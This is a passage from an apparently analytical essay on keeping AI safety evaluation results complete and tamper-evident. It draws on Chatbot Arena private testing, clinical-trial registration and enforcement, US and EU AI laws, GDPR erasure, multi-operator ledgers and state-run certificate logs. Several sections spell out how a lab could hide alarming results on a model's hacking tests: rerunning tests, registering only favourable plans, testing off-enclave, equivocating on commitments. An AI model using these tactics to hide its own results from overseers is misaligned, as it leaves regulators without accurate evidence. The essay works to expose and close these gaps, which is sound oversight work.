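Some logs can also prove that a particular entry is absent, but this doesn't help the regulator, because the test may have taken place without being recorded.

The lab could also repeat one test until it liked the result. The count of 14 hacking tasks would vary from run to run. If the model has a 7% chance on each task, the lowest count in twenty runs would typically be about 8. If the lab logged only that run, the result would be genuine, and a regulator who replayed it with the recorded seed would get the same count.

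### Picking the best of 27

Companies have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, drew on records of about two million of these contests. In a sample from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta was testing on the main leaderboard just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

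Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores of *n* such variants, then on average

E[max(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*)] > E[*sₖ*]

whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary. To see this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice without telling the operator that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

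The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from such error. The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and one part of their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while another puts it at about 50 points for twenty. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test privately. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

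Arena's best point is that voting continues after a model's release, so new votes gradually correct a lucky score. If more than ten models were in private testing at once, it plans to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Safety reports don't get this correction. If the lab publishes the run with 8 successes, the figure won't move back towards 14 unless somebody else tests the model.

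Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many private variants each company can test at once. The operator could do this fairly easily because all the contests take place on its own site. But when a lab tests a model on its own computers, no outsider has a list of the runs.

### Making a missing result visible

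The lab could preregister each test, which means logging a plan beforehand with the hash of the snapshot, the tasks, the number of attempts, the score that will count and the date the result is due. A monitor could then flag any plan with no result by that date. The lab can defeat this by running the test privately first and registering only the plans it expects to turn out well. If the evaluator uses a random value to pick the tasks after the lab has registered the plan, the lab learns less from a rehearsal, but it will still have a good idea of how well its model hacks. The lab could also write a vague plan that leaves it free to choose a flattering score later, or blame a missing result on a technical fault. A regulator would find that excuse hard to reject, because tests do sometimes crash.

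Numbering the runs would expose gaps, as it does with commitments. But if the lab assigns the numbers itself, it can see a run's score before deciding whether to number it. The log should therefore issue the number when the test starts, although this still depends on the lab requesting one.

When an outside evaluator runs a test, the evaluator and the lab can each log the start and the result under their own keys. If the lab leaves out a run, the evaluator's entry exposes the omission. This works as long as at least one of them wants the result on record. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may agree to leave the result out, or its contract may let the lab decide. Double entries also can't reveal tests that the lab runs by itself.

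An enclave's program could also send a start entry to the log, wait for the receipt and only then decrypt the evaluator's tasks. If the lab cut the power because the early results looked bad, the start entry would remain in the log with no result beside it. The log should keep the count of runs, because a lab that controls the machine might be able to reset a counter in the enclave's saved data by restoring an old copy. The record would then be nearly complete for private tasks that only this program can decrypt, since the lab would have no copy to practise on.

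But the lab still has its own weights and can write its own hacking tasks, so it can run tests on a different computer, where no enclave can detect them. To prove that it had run no other tests, the lab would have to account for everything its machines had done, and a 200-task test that takes less than three hours on one GPU is easy to hide among the work of training a model.

Better reporting forms don't solve this either. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a framework of what should accompany a result, including preregistration, pilot runs and an account of the testing process. However, their public platform covers only items that are likely to appear in published documents, and leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. They worried that asking for unpublished information would discourage people from using the platform's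 reporting cards, as happened with earlier forms. This seems sensible for a voluntary scheme, but it means the cards can't reveal unpublished scores, only settings missing from published ones. Even for published results, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the platform covers.

### What registration did in heart trials

Medical researchers have been dealing with missing results for longer. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000, they describe a trial and declare its main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence about the effect of registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published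 before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later. The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin focused on large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished trials explain little of the drop. They attribute it to how researchers choose which outcome to report. A heart trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one measure, it has a 22% chance of looking beneficial on at least one of ten independent measures. Researchers who haven't declared a main outcome can report whichever measure looks beneficial as the trial's finding. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one,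 so almost half might have looked successful if the main outcome hadn't been declared.

Other things changed around 2000. Routine heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible explanation. The institute also became more closely involved in designing trials. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin found little support for the idea that later trials compared drugs with more effective treatments. They say their study can't show that registration caused the drop.

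Their list of trials gives further reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many were probably under way before anyone could register them on ClinicalTrials.gov. The later trials also had harder targets. About half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. Harder targets don't explain the whole drop, though, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, the number with a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Very large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and the main outcome significantly favoured the treatment in only 33.

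Registration probably accounts for some of the change in heart trials, but nobody can tell from these data how much. The equivalent for the hacking test would be for the lab to declare beforehand whether the first attempt or the best of twenty counts. The lab then couldn't choose the more flattering score afterwards, but it could still hide the whole test.

### A legal duty that many ignored

A 2007 law requires many US sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre tested how well this worked. They downloaded the whole registry and wrote software to identify the covered trials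 whose results were due by September 2019.

Of 4,209 such trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reporting on time. DeVito and colleagues checked only whether sponsors had posted results on the registry, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

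The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it, could have collected over $4 billion, but they found no sign that it had collected any. "Compliance is only ever going to be as good as enforcement," DeVito told The Transmitter, in *Sponsors of clinical trials may report data late or never*.

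Newer figures suggest a modest improvement. In 2026 the FDA put the share of trials with no results at 29.6%, compared with the 36% DeVito's team found, though it used its own method to decide which trials the law probably covers. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA still seems not to have fined anyone. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, lists 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page also lists eight notices and no penalty amounts. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

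Europe has a similar problem under a law that took effect in 2022. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a check of the first 234 trials whose results were due on the new European registry. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, some of the main outcomes or both. Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked the contents of the files. In EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the regulators list reminders, better guidance and closer monitoring, and say that member states are considering further measures. An evaluation log that accepted bare hashes would be even easier to fill with junk, because the hash of an empty file looks like the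 hash of any other file, so somebody with the power to demand the files would have to open them.

Even a poorly enforced duty to report results may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' trials with results due by October 2020 had none on the US registry, and almost none of those trials were under a legal duty to post them. The comparison is rough because the universities may have published results elsewhere.

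Because the US registry lists trials and their completion dates, DeVito's team could identify 2,487 that had missed the deadline for reporting results. They built a public website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. Outsiders can't make such a list for AI safety tests because they don't know which tests the labs have started.

### Why a voluntary record rewards omission

Distrusting labs that stay silent doesn't solve the problem, because customers can't tell hidden failures from untested models. Suppose there are 100 models, half of which would fail a certain safety test. Labs test 60 of them, publish the 30 passes and hide the 30 failures. Customers then have no result for 70 models. Of these, 50 would fail, made up of the 30 hidden failures and half of the 40 untested models. A careful customer should therefore give each of the 70 models a 71% chance of failing. That estimate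 hurts a lab's reputation, but less than admitting that its model had failed would.

If customers knew that labs had tested every model, they could infer that an unpublished result was a failure, and a lab would gain nothing by hiding it. Economists call this unravelling, because the labs with the best results publish first and the others then have to follow. Unravelling does not happen when a lab can plausibly say that it never ran the test.

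A lab could promise to log everything, but customers couldn't verify that it had kept the promise. Keeping it would also make the lab look worse than a less honest rival. If two labs with equally dangerous models each run twenty tests and get eight alarming results, the lab that logs all eight will appear to have the more dangerous model if its rival omits them. Voluntary logging therefore most disadvantages the lab that does it properly, and competition pushes other labs to leave out alarming results.

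Unrecorded results are the strongest case for a mandate. A binding duty would put rival labs under the same rule and penalise omissions. If it also required labs to run the test, they couldn't explain a missing result by saying that they had never tested the model. A state could also let inspectors search a lab's computers and question its staff, and protect employees who report a hidden test. No log can do these things, and without them a test that a lab runs privately on its own machines may not come to light.

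The duty has to come from outside the lab, but not necessarily from a state. Kaplan and Irvin note that many leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A large customer or a leaderboard could set a similar condition for AI models, but it would have less power than a state to search for hidden tests, and a lab that disliked the condition could take its model elsewhere.

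A penalty also has to be credible. A lab that cares only about money will hide a result if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For US drug trials, that chance has so far been close to zero, but many sponsors report anyway, perhaps because they want to obey the law or need the regulator's goodwill when they seek approval for their next product.

### Would a duty to log discourage testing?

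A lab that has to log every test may decide to run fewer. Engineers test rough versions of a model throughout training to find its faults, and journalists, competitors and anyone suing the company could use a permanent list of failures. A badly designed rule could make not looking for problems at all the safest legal choice for a lab. Arena defends private testing on the grounds that early feedback helps developers find their best models, which benefits everyone, but it gives no evidence that publishing all the scores would reduce testing. Singh and colleagues agree that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous, but still want every score published.

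The law could limit the duty to models that are close to release. US drug law similarly exempts the earliest trials in humans and small feasibility studies of devices. The limit needs careful wording, because a lab could otherwise call any bad run exploratory. If the rule covered only tests of the exact weights released to the public, the lab could test a snapshot, change a few weights and release the altered model under a new hash. The rule would have to cover closely related versions of the released model, such as every snapshot from the last month of training.

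Labs could also log a commitment on the day of the test, open it to the regulator and publish the report after a fixed delay. Sponsors of American clinical trials already get a year to report results, and can apply for longer if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product. A delay would protect unreleased products and give the lab time to fix a problem before competitors heard of it, but the record could still be used against the lab in court.

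A list of compulsory tests would deal with the objection more directly, since a lab couldn't avoid a bad result by not looking, but the list would only cover dangers that regulators have thought of. Researchers are more likely to find new dangers when they try things that aren't on the list, and a duty to log such experiments might deter them. It seems better to require complete records for a defined set of tests and to exempt exploratory work, even though some labs will use the exemption to hide results.

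## What changes when a regulator requires the ledger

Different mandates would affect the record very differently. One law could make labs log every result from a defined set of tests but let them choose where. Another could make them use a ledger that the government licenses, reads and edits.

### Six powers

| Power | What it can strengthen | What it can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Require an entry | completeness, because omitting a result becomes an offence | labs' willingness to run tests that the law doesn't require |
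| Name the ledger | searching, because readers have one place to look | the evaluator's ability to go elsewhere if an operator refuses a report |
| Admit the operators | competence and accountability | independence, because all the operators need the same licence |
| Admit the writers | certainty about who signed an entry | completeness, because critics may not get in |
| Control the readers | protection of trade secrets and dangerous details | the chance that somebody notices a false or missing entry |
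| Order changes or deletions | privacy and the correction of errors | integrity |

When a regulator requires a lab to make an entry, the duty applies only to the lab. Nobody gains the ability to rewrite the ledger, halt it or close it to new entries, so a decentralised ledger stays decentralised. The regulator's other five powers give it some control over the record itself.

Requiring a specific ledger makes it easy to see when a lab has logged nothing, but it also gives the ledger's operator a monopoly. If the operator ignores an evaluator's report, recording it on another ledger doesn't count. The law could reduce this danger by requiring the operator to accept every properly signed report and return a receipt within a day. A regulator could help with disputes over whether the operator refused a report, because a court can hear them and the ledger's witnesses can't settle them with cryptography.

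If a regulator chooses who can operate the ledger, it can exclude a company that a lab secretly owns. But an operator that needs its licence renewed may agree to an informal request that no court would have ordered.

A regulator could use a SCITT service's registration policy to control who writes to the ledger, for instance by accepting only evaluators on an official register. This would keep out junk and impostors, but also an unregistered researcher who tested the released model and counted 40 successes where the registered evaluator had counted 14.

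Restricting who can read the log is harder to justify, because a commitment already hides the report. If only the regulator can read the log, nobody else can notice that a lab's new model has no entries, or that the lab never disclosed the report behind entry 512. The regulator can order a correction without harm, since entry 513 can correct entry 512 and leave it in place, but removing entry 512 would break every later consistency proof.

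### Seven operators under legal orders

The ledger run by two labs, two evaluators, two universities and a regulator requires five of seven votes for an entry, so it can tolerate two faulty operators. An operator that lies under a court order counts as faulty, just like one that lies for money. Suppose a government wants to remove the report with 14 successes.

If the regulator orders three operators to stop, only four votes remain, too few to approve new entries, and the ledger halts for everyone, including labs in other countries. Readers can still check old entries in the remaining copies, but the evaluator can't add a report it finishes that week.

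Getting a false entry accepted takes more work. The government has to order three operators to sign both the real entry 512 and a false one. It also has to split the four honest operators into two pairs that see different versions, perhaps by making internet companies delay messages. Each version then gets five votes. Once the delayed messages arrive, the honest operators can prove that the other three signed both versions, but some readers may already have relied on the false one.

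If the government can give orders to five operators, it can have them write a new history. The five drop entry 512, re-sign everything after it and carry on without the other two, who still hold the old history with its five original signatures. That old copy proves that at least three operators signed both histories. If the government can also silence the last two operators, that evidence disappears, and readers have to rely on old roots that they saved or that somebody anchored elsewhere.

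Operators that one authority can command count as one operator, even if they are separate companies. A ledger with 3*f* + 1 operators tolerates *f* faulty ones, so no authority should be able to command more than *f*. This requires at least four authorities, whatever the size of the ledger. Seven operators could be split two, two, two and one, and a hundred could be split into four groups of up to 33. Adding more American companies to a ledger whose operators are already mostly American does not protect it from an American order.

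Four authorities are enough only if they act separately, because two governments with two operators each could together halt the ledger. To withstand any two governments, each of the seven operators would need to answer to a different government. Operators in different countries may also be less independent than they appear. A government can reach an operator through its parent company or the firm that hosts its servers, and operators in four EU countries are all subject to the same EU regulation.

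### Europe's qualified ledgers

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, already includes rules for electronic ledgers. *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024), as the legal publisher Better Regulation reproduces it, sets four conditions for a "qualified" ledger. One or more qualified trust service providers (companies that a national supervisor has approved) must create and manage it. The ledger must also establish where each record came from, keep the records in a unique chronological order and make any later change immediately detectable.

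If a ledger meets these conditions, courts presume that its records are intact and in the right order, according to *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024), from the same publisher. If the lab claimed that somebody had altered entry 512, it would have to produce evidence. The presumption doesn't cover whether the model really completed 14 tasks.

Using a qualified ledger is voluntary. Article 45k forbids courts from rejecting an electronic ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or unqualified. An evaluator could still present a Bitcoin timestamp, but would have to persuade the court that the method works.

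In December 2025 the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2531 added technical rules for providers. They must link records with hash lists or hash trees, using SHA-256 or stronger, keep their signing keys in certified hardware, and run penetration tests every year. Users who submit records must sign or seal them with qualified certificates, so anyone who wanted to report a hidden test anonymously would first have to prove their identity to a certificate provider.

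Providers must also give their supervisor a month's notice of any planned change that may significantly affect the service. *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a position paper from the German trade body Bitkom, objected to the draft because providers have to install urgent security fixes as soon as possible. The final rule gives providers 24 hours to report unplanned changes, which probably covers emergencies. Whether a change counts as planned could soon matter to a provider that has to replace its signature method because of the December 2026 findings.

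CEN's *Policy and security requirements on trust services on electronic ledgers* (CEN/TS 18264:2026) excludes permissionless ledgers from its scope in clause 5.2, but doesn't ban them. The stated reason is that EU rules require providers to manage access and to have a plan for closing down, which permissionless ledgers can't do. Clause 5.1 allows a centralised ledger, in which one provider stores the only complete copy and makes all the decisions. Such a ledger can meet the EU's conditions, but Bitcoin can't because no approved company manages it.

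The law leaves evaluators free to choose, but it could become much stricter if another law referred to it. For example, if a future AI law required labs to put evaluation reports in a qualified ledger, supervisors would have the power to admit the ledger's operators, and only people and organisations with qualified certificates could write to the ledger.

### What AI laws require of evaluation records

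The main AI laws require developers to produce documents, publish some and keep the rest. None requires a ledger, an outside log or even a hash.

California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it has to publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to explain the redactions and keep the full information for five years. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and those summaries are exempt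 from California's public records law.

New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The penalty for failing to publish a required document is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office that administers the Act may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which might let it ask for hashes without a new law. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but the final Act doesn't (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

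From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. They must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which a monitor's software could easily read. The law also exempts some information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

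The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request. Developers of the most capable models must also run and document adversarial tests. The logs the Act mentions are automatic records of what a high-risk system does in use, not of evaluation reports.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. No published part of it is known to require a ledger.

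*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The rules on redaction leave a gap in that checking. Suppose a lab publishes a redacted report in 2027 and a regulator asks for the full version in 2031. The lab hands over a file from its own archive, and the regulator can't tell whether it is the 2027 version. If the lab had hashed the full report section by section and published the root hash in 2027, the regulator could check the whole file against it in seconds. Each state could require this without setting up or naming a ledger.

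A published root wouldn't reveal missing results. California and New York require summaries of the assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so the developer largely decides what they cover. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. A lab that reported twelve reassuring tests and omitted eight alarming ones might break that rule, but somebody would have to discover the eight. The Illinois auditors may be best placed to find them, because they must examine the developer's internal controls.

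### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often lets people have their personal data erased, and it requires organisations to delete such data once they no longer need it. An evaluation report may name its testers and quote real people in its transcripts. Even a public key is personal data if it can identify the person who signs with it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, addressed this conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for keeping data. If a blockchain's designers provided no way to delete data, complying with the law "may require deleting the whole blockchain". Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani had objected that a similar passage in the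 draft overlooked the permanence that defines a blockchain.

In practice, the evaluator can keep the report off the ledger and record only a commitment, SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the manifest and *r* is random data. If someone has a right to erasure, the evaluator deletes *m* and *r*. The hash stays in the ledger, but nobody can connect it to a person by guessing what *m* contained. The EDPB broadly accepts this approach, though its guidance on hashes is not entirely consistent. In one passage it recommends keyed hashes as proof that a file existed, and in another it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. It also warns that a hash made with random data is personal data, at least until the organisation deletes the random data.

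The EDPB is more comfortable with commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that they reveal nothing even to somebody with unlimited computing power. These have a disadvantage for safety reports, because no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. The standard example is the Pedersen commitment,

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are public values, often points on an elliptic curve. For every possible *m* there is some *r* that gives the same *C*, so *C* alone reveals nothing about *m*. But a lab that could find the number *x* for which *h* = *g*ˣ could replace *m* with any other value, *m*′, by calculating

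*r*′ = *r* + (*m* − *m*′)/*x*

with the arithmetic done modulo the size of the group. It could then open a commitment to 14 as a commitment to 4. On an elliptic curve, finding *x* is the sort of problem that the December 2026 findings may have made easier. An ordinary hash with 32 random bytes looks like the better choice for evaluation reports, even if it takes more work to satisfy the privacy rules.

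Erasure could also give a dishonest lab an excuse to destroy evidence. If one tester asked the lab to remove their name, the lab could delete *r* for the whole report, and nobody could open the commitment after that. Hashing each section separately prevents this, because the lab then needs to delete only the section with the names and that section's random data.

Correcting a record is easier than erasing it. The EDPB accepts that adding an entry that cancels an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to correct personal data, even though the earlier entry stays visible. This wouldn't be enough if the error itself had to be removed.

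A mandate could make a permanent ledger easier to defend. The EDPB says that a law requiring a blockchain for a particular purpose may restrict people's rights over their data, as long as the restriction is necessary, proportionate and clearly defined. It advises legislators who write such a law to specify how public the data should be. A lab that chose a permanent ledger voluntarily would have to justify the choice itself.

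The guidelines also favour permissioned ledgers, and tell organisations to consider alternatives only if they have well-documented reasons. Critics complained during the public consultation that this would undermine decentralisation or even "ban Bitcoin". In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) kept its position because a permissioned ledger makes it easier to establish who is responsible for what. That is a fair point about privacy, since somebody has to answer an erasure request. However, a government that wanted entry 512 dropped could use the same list of responsible parties to find out whom to order. The EDPB's reason hardly applies to bare commitments that contain no personal data.

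### Who should be in charge

Supporters of a state-run ledger can argue that a record has little use if nobody has to act on it. A regulator can demand the files behind a hash, check that they aren't empty and fine a lab that has logged nothing. It can also find out which developers should be making entries. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed with it, although the list won't show which tests they ran. Both New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering their laws. Similar fees could give a log steady funding, whereas many of today's witnesses work for free.

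An approved operator is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous group of miners. If the operator loses entries or refuses a valid report, the evaluator can complain to the supervisor or sue. Small evaluators may value this more than the ability to detect equivocation, because they lack the resources for a long technical dispute with a lab.

But concentrating these powers in one office gives everyone who wants to change the record a single place to apply pressure. A lab can lobby the office, and a new government can replace its head. The government may also have reasons to hide a result. If a model fails a safety test after the armed forces have started using it or the regulator has approved it, officials could find the report as embarrassing as the lab does.

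California and New York laws already exempt developers' incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests, partly to protect security and trade secrets. Such secrecy is sensible for instructions on how to attack a power grid, but it would be much less sensible to hide the existence of a test, because outside monitors can't ask about a missing result if they don't know that anybody planned the test.

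Barring evaluators from writing to the ledger may do the most damage, because it is hard to detect from outside. Whoever runs the official register can require training and insurance that only large firms can afford, or leave a critical evaluator's application pending for a year. The ledger would still pass every technical check, but its readers would not know that the evaluator had counted 40.

There is a convincing case for the state to impose duties, carry out inspections and set penalties, and it can do all three without running the ledger. There is a weaker case for it to approve ledger operators, since someone has to enforce a duty to accept valid reports. Most of the dangers come from letting the same authority also choose the only ledger and decide who may write to it or read it.

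### Lehdonvirta's paradox

The social scientist Vili Lehdonvirta raised a more basic objection in a 2016 essay, *The blockchain paradox*. A blockchain can enforce rules without a trusted central party, but people still have to make the rules and change them when something goes wrong. Lehdonvirta concludes that if they have a good way to do that, they no longer need a blockchain, because they already have an institution they trust, and it could enforce the rules with ordinary technology.

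This argument applies well to an evaluation ledger under a regulator. If the regulator decides what goes in, who runs the ledger and how to settle disputes, it could put the reports in a database, and the seven organisations would not need to vote.

One reply is that making rules and applying them call for different kinds of trust. A regulator makes rules occasionally and in public, but an official could quietly delete one of ten thousand entries. People may accept the regulator's rules and still want proof that it follows them.

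A lab that trusts today's regulator may not trust the one in office in 2035, and an append-only record makes it hard for later officials to rewrite what earlier ones accepted. Different parties also trust different institutions. American and Chinese regulators might agree on what an evaluation report should contain, but neither would likely accept the other's database as the only copy.

People who disagree with a blockchain's governors can also keep running the old version. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and most of the network adopted new software that returned the money. A minority refused and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. People overruled the code, which supports Lehdonvirta's argument, but they couldn't erase the old history.

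These replies justify independent copies and proofs that nobody has altered past entries. A witnessed log provides both if its readers or witnesses also keep the entries. Only the disagreement between countries gives much reason for a ledger that several operators run together, and even then each country could run its own log and let the other's organisations witness it. Lehdonvirta's argument therefore counts strongly against a blockchain that a single regulator governs, but only weakly against making the regulator's own record tamper-evident.

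### Several logs of the developer's choice

As a compromise, the regulator could require the entry but let the developer choose the logs. For each test on a defined list, the developer would register a commitment to its plan, and later one to the result, in at least three logs. These logs would have separate owners, fall under different legal authorities, accept independent witnesses and let anyone read the entries. Outside evaluators could register their own reports in whichever logs they liked. The regulator would receive the full files, and the public would get a redacted report after a fixed delay.

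Recording a report with three operators makes it harder to suppress. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of losing or dropping the report. If the operators are independent, the chance that all three lose or drop it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If one court can command all three, the chance that the report disappears could still be close to 10%. Having operators under different legal authorities therefore matters at least as much as the number of logs, as it does in the ledger with seven operators.

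The lab might choose three log operators willing to backdate its entries. If the law required each log to timestamp its root in the Bitcoin blockchain every day, the operators could backdate an entry by about a day at most. If the lab sent a result of 14 to one log and 4 to another under the same sequence number, the regulator's software could detect the conflict without opening either commitment.

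Witnesses need protection from legal orders too. In Valsorda's example with ten witnesses, ordinary readers require three signatures, and monitors, who check the log most carefully, require eight. If a government silenced three witnesses, the log would seem to work normally for readers, but monitors could no longer accept its new states. Monitors should treat a sudden loss of signatures as a warning, and the witnesses should be as widely spread as the logs.

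The hardest part of a mandate is deciding which logs satisfy it. If the regulator keeps a list of approved logs, it controls which operators can take part, and it can threaten to remove a log that records an awkward report. The law could instead set requirements that anybody can test with software, such as valid consistency proofs, enough witnesses and a minimum time online. Ownership and legal control are harder to test, so a regulator or court would still have to judge some cases. Whoever removes a log should at least publish the reasons and apply the decision only to future entries, so that old receipts remain valid.

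Letting the lab choose the logs gives inspectors and auditors a record that the state can't edit undetected, though it doesn't help anyone find a test that the lab ran in secret. If an inspector finds twenty sets of transcripts but the logs contain twelve results, neither the lab nor a friendly official can add the other eight afterwards and pretend they were always there.

A government could also pressure the lab without touching the logs. It could forbid the lab to register a result, or to open a commitment already in the logs. If the lab had registered its test plan beforehand, everyone could see that the result was overdue, but not whether the cause was a government order, a crash or the lab hiding something. A foreign evaluator with access to the released model could still run the test again and log its own result.

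## State-controlled records in practice

No government is known to have required labs to record evaluation reports in a ledger, so evidence about mandates has to come from other records. Governments already run or approve records of website certificates, court evidence, official files and land titles. The same three questions apply to each: who could rewrite it, who could refuse an entry, and who outside the state could detect a rewrite or a refusal.

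### Russia's certificate authority

Russia set up a national certificate authority in March 2022, after foreign certificate authorities began refusing Russian customers because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The Ministry of Digital Development runs it and controls its root certificate, which vouches for every certificate the authority issues. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge don't trust this root, so the ministry asks people to install it or use a browser that includes it, such as the one made by the Russian search company Yandex.

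A bank customer who installs the root certificate gives the ministry more power than online banking requires. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) points out that the ministry can use the root to certify any domain, including Gmail, and that Russian internet providers already carry state equipment that inspects traffic. The state could intercept a user's connection to Gmail, present its own certificate and read the messages without triggering a browser warning.

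In 2019, Kazakhstan's government told people to install a state certificate and used it to intercept encrypted traffic. Outside researchers detected the interception by sending connections into the country and found that it affected a few dozen domains, mostly social media and communication services. Apple, Google and Mozilla then blocked the certificate, even for people who had installed it.

Nobody has documented similar interception with the Russian root. Dirksen (2025), in *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception*, looked for it by requesting about 1.6 million domains from one connection in Russia and one in Germany, using both Chrome and Yandex Browser. Some certificates differed in ways that could indicate either interception or misconfiguration. Finding no suspicious certificates would not have ruled out interception, because Dirksen assumes that a state afraid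 of exposure would target ordinary users rather than research machines.

The authority met a real need, since banks still had to have certificates. In *Russia preparing for MitM*, a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, MCC CS (2022) proposed that Firefox accept the root only for Russian addresses. This would have kept bank websites working without letting the state impersonate Gmail. Another participant replied that browsers don't include a root unless it meets the industry's technical and policy requirements, and that the ministry's root didn't.

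### Who runs the Russian logs

Yandex tried a similar restriction in its own browser. According to Feisty Duck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*, the company planned to accept the ministry's certificates only for domains on an approved list, and to run a log for them. For certificates issued since 19 May 2022, the browser instead checks for an entry in a public log, according to Yandex's *National certification authority certificates*. The list could stop a false certificate for Gmail from working, as long as nobody added Gmail to it, whereas a log can only reveal the certificate to somebody who checks.

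Yandex runs the most important log. Under its *Certificate Transparency policy*, Yandex's browser accepts a national certificate if it carries a timestamp from this log. Yandex says the browser will "soon" also require a timestamp from another log on its list, but the policy names no other operator. Yandex decides which logs to admit, checks whether they are working, and may remove one at any time.

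The rules for the logs themselves are good. An operator must let anyone download and share the entries, may only add to the log, and must show everyone the same tree. People outside Russia are therefore entitled to read the logs and save their roots, and could tell if Yandex later changed an entry they had seen.

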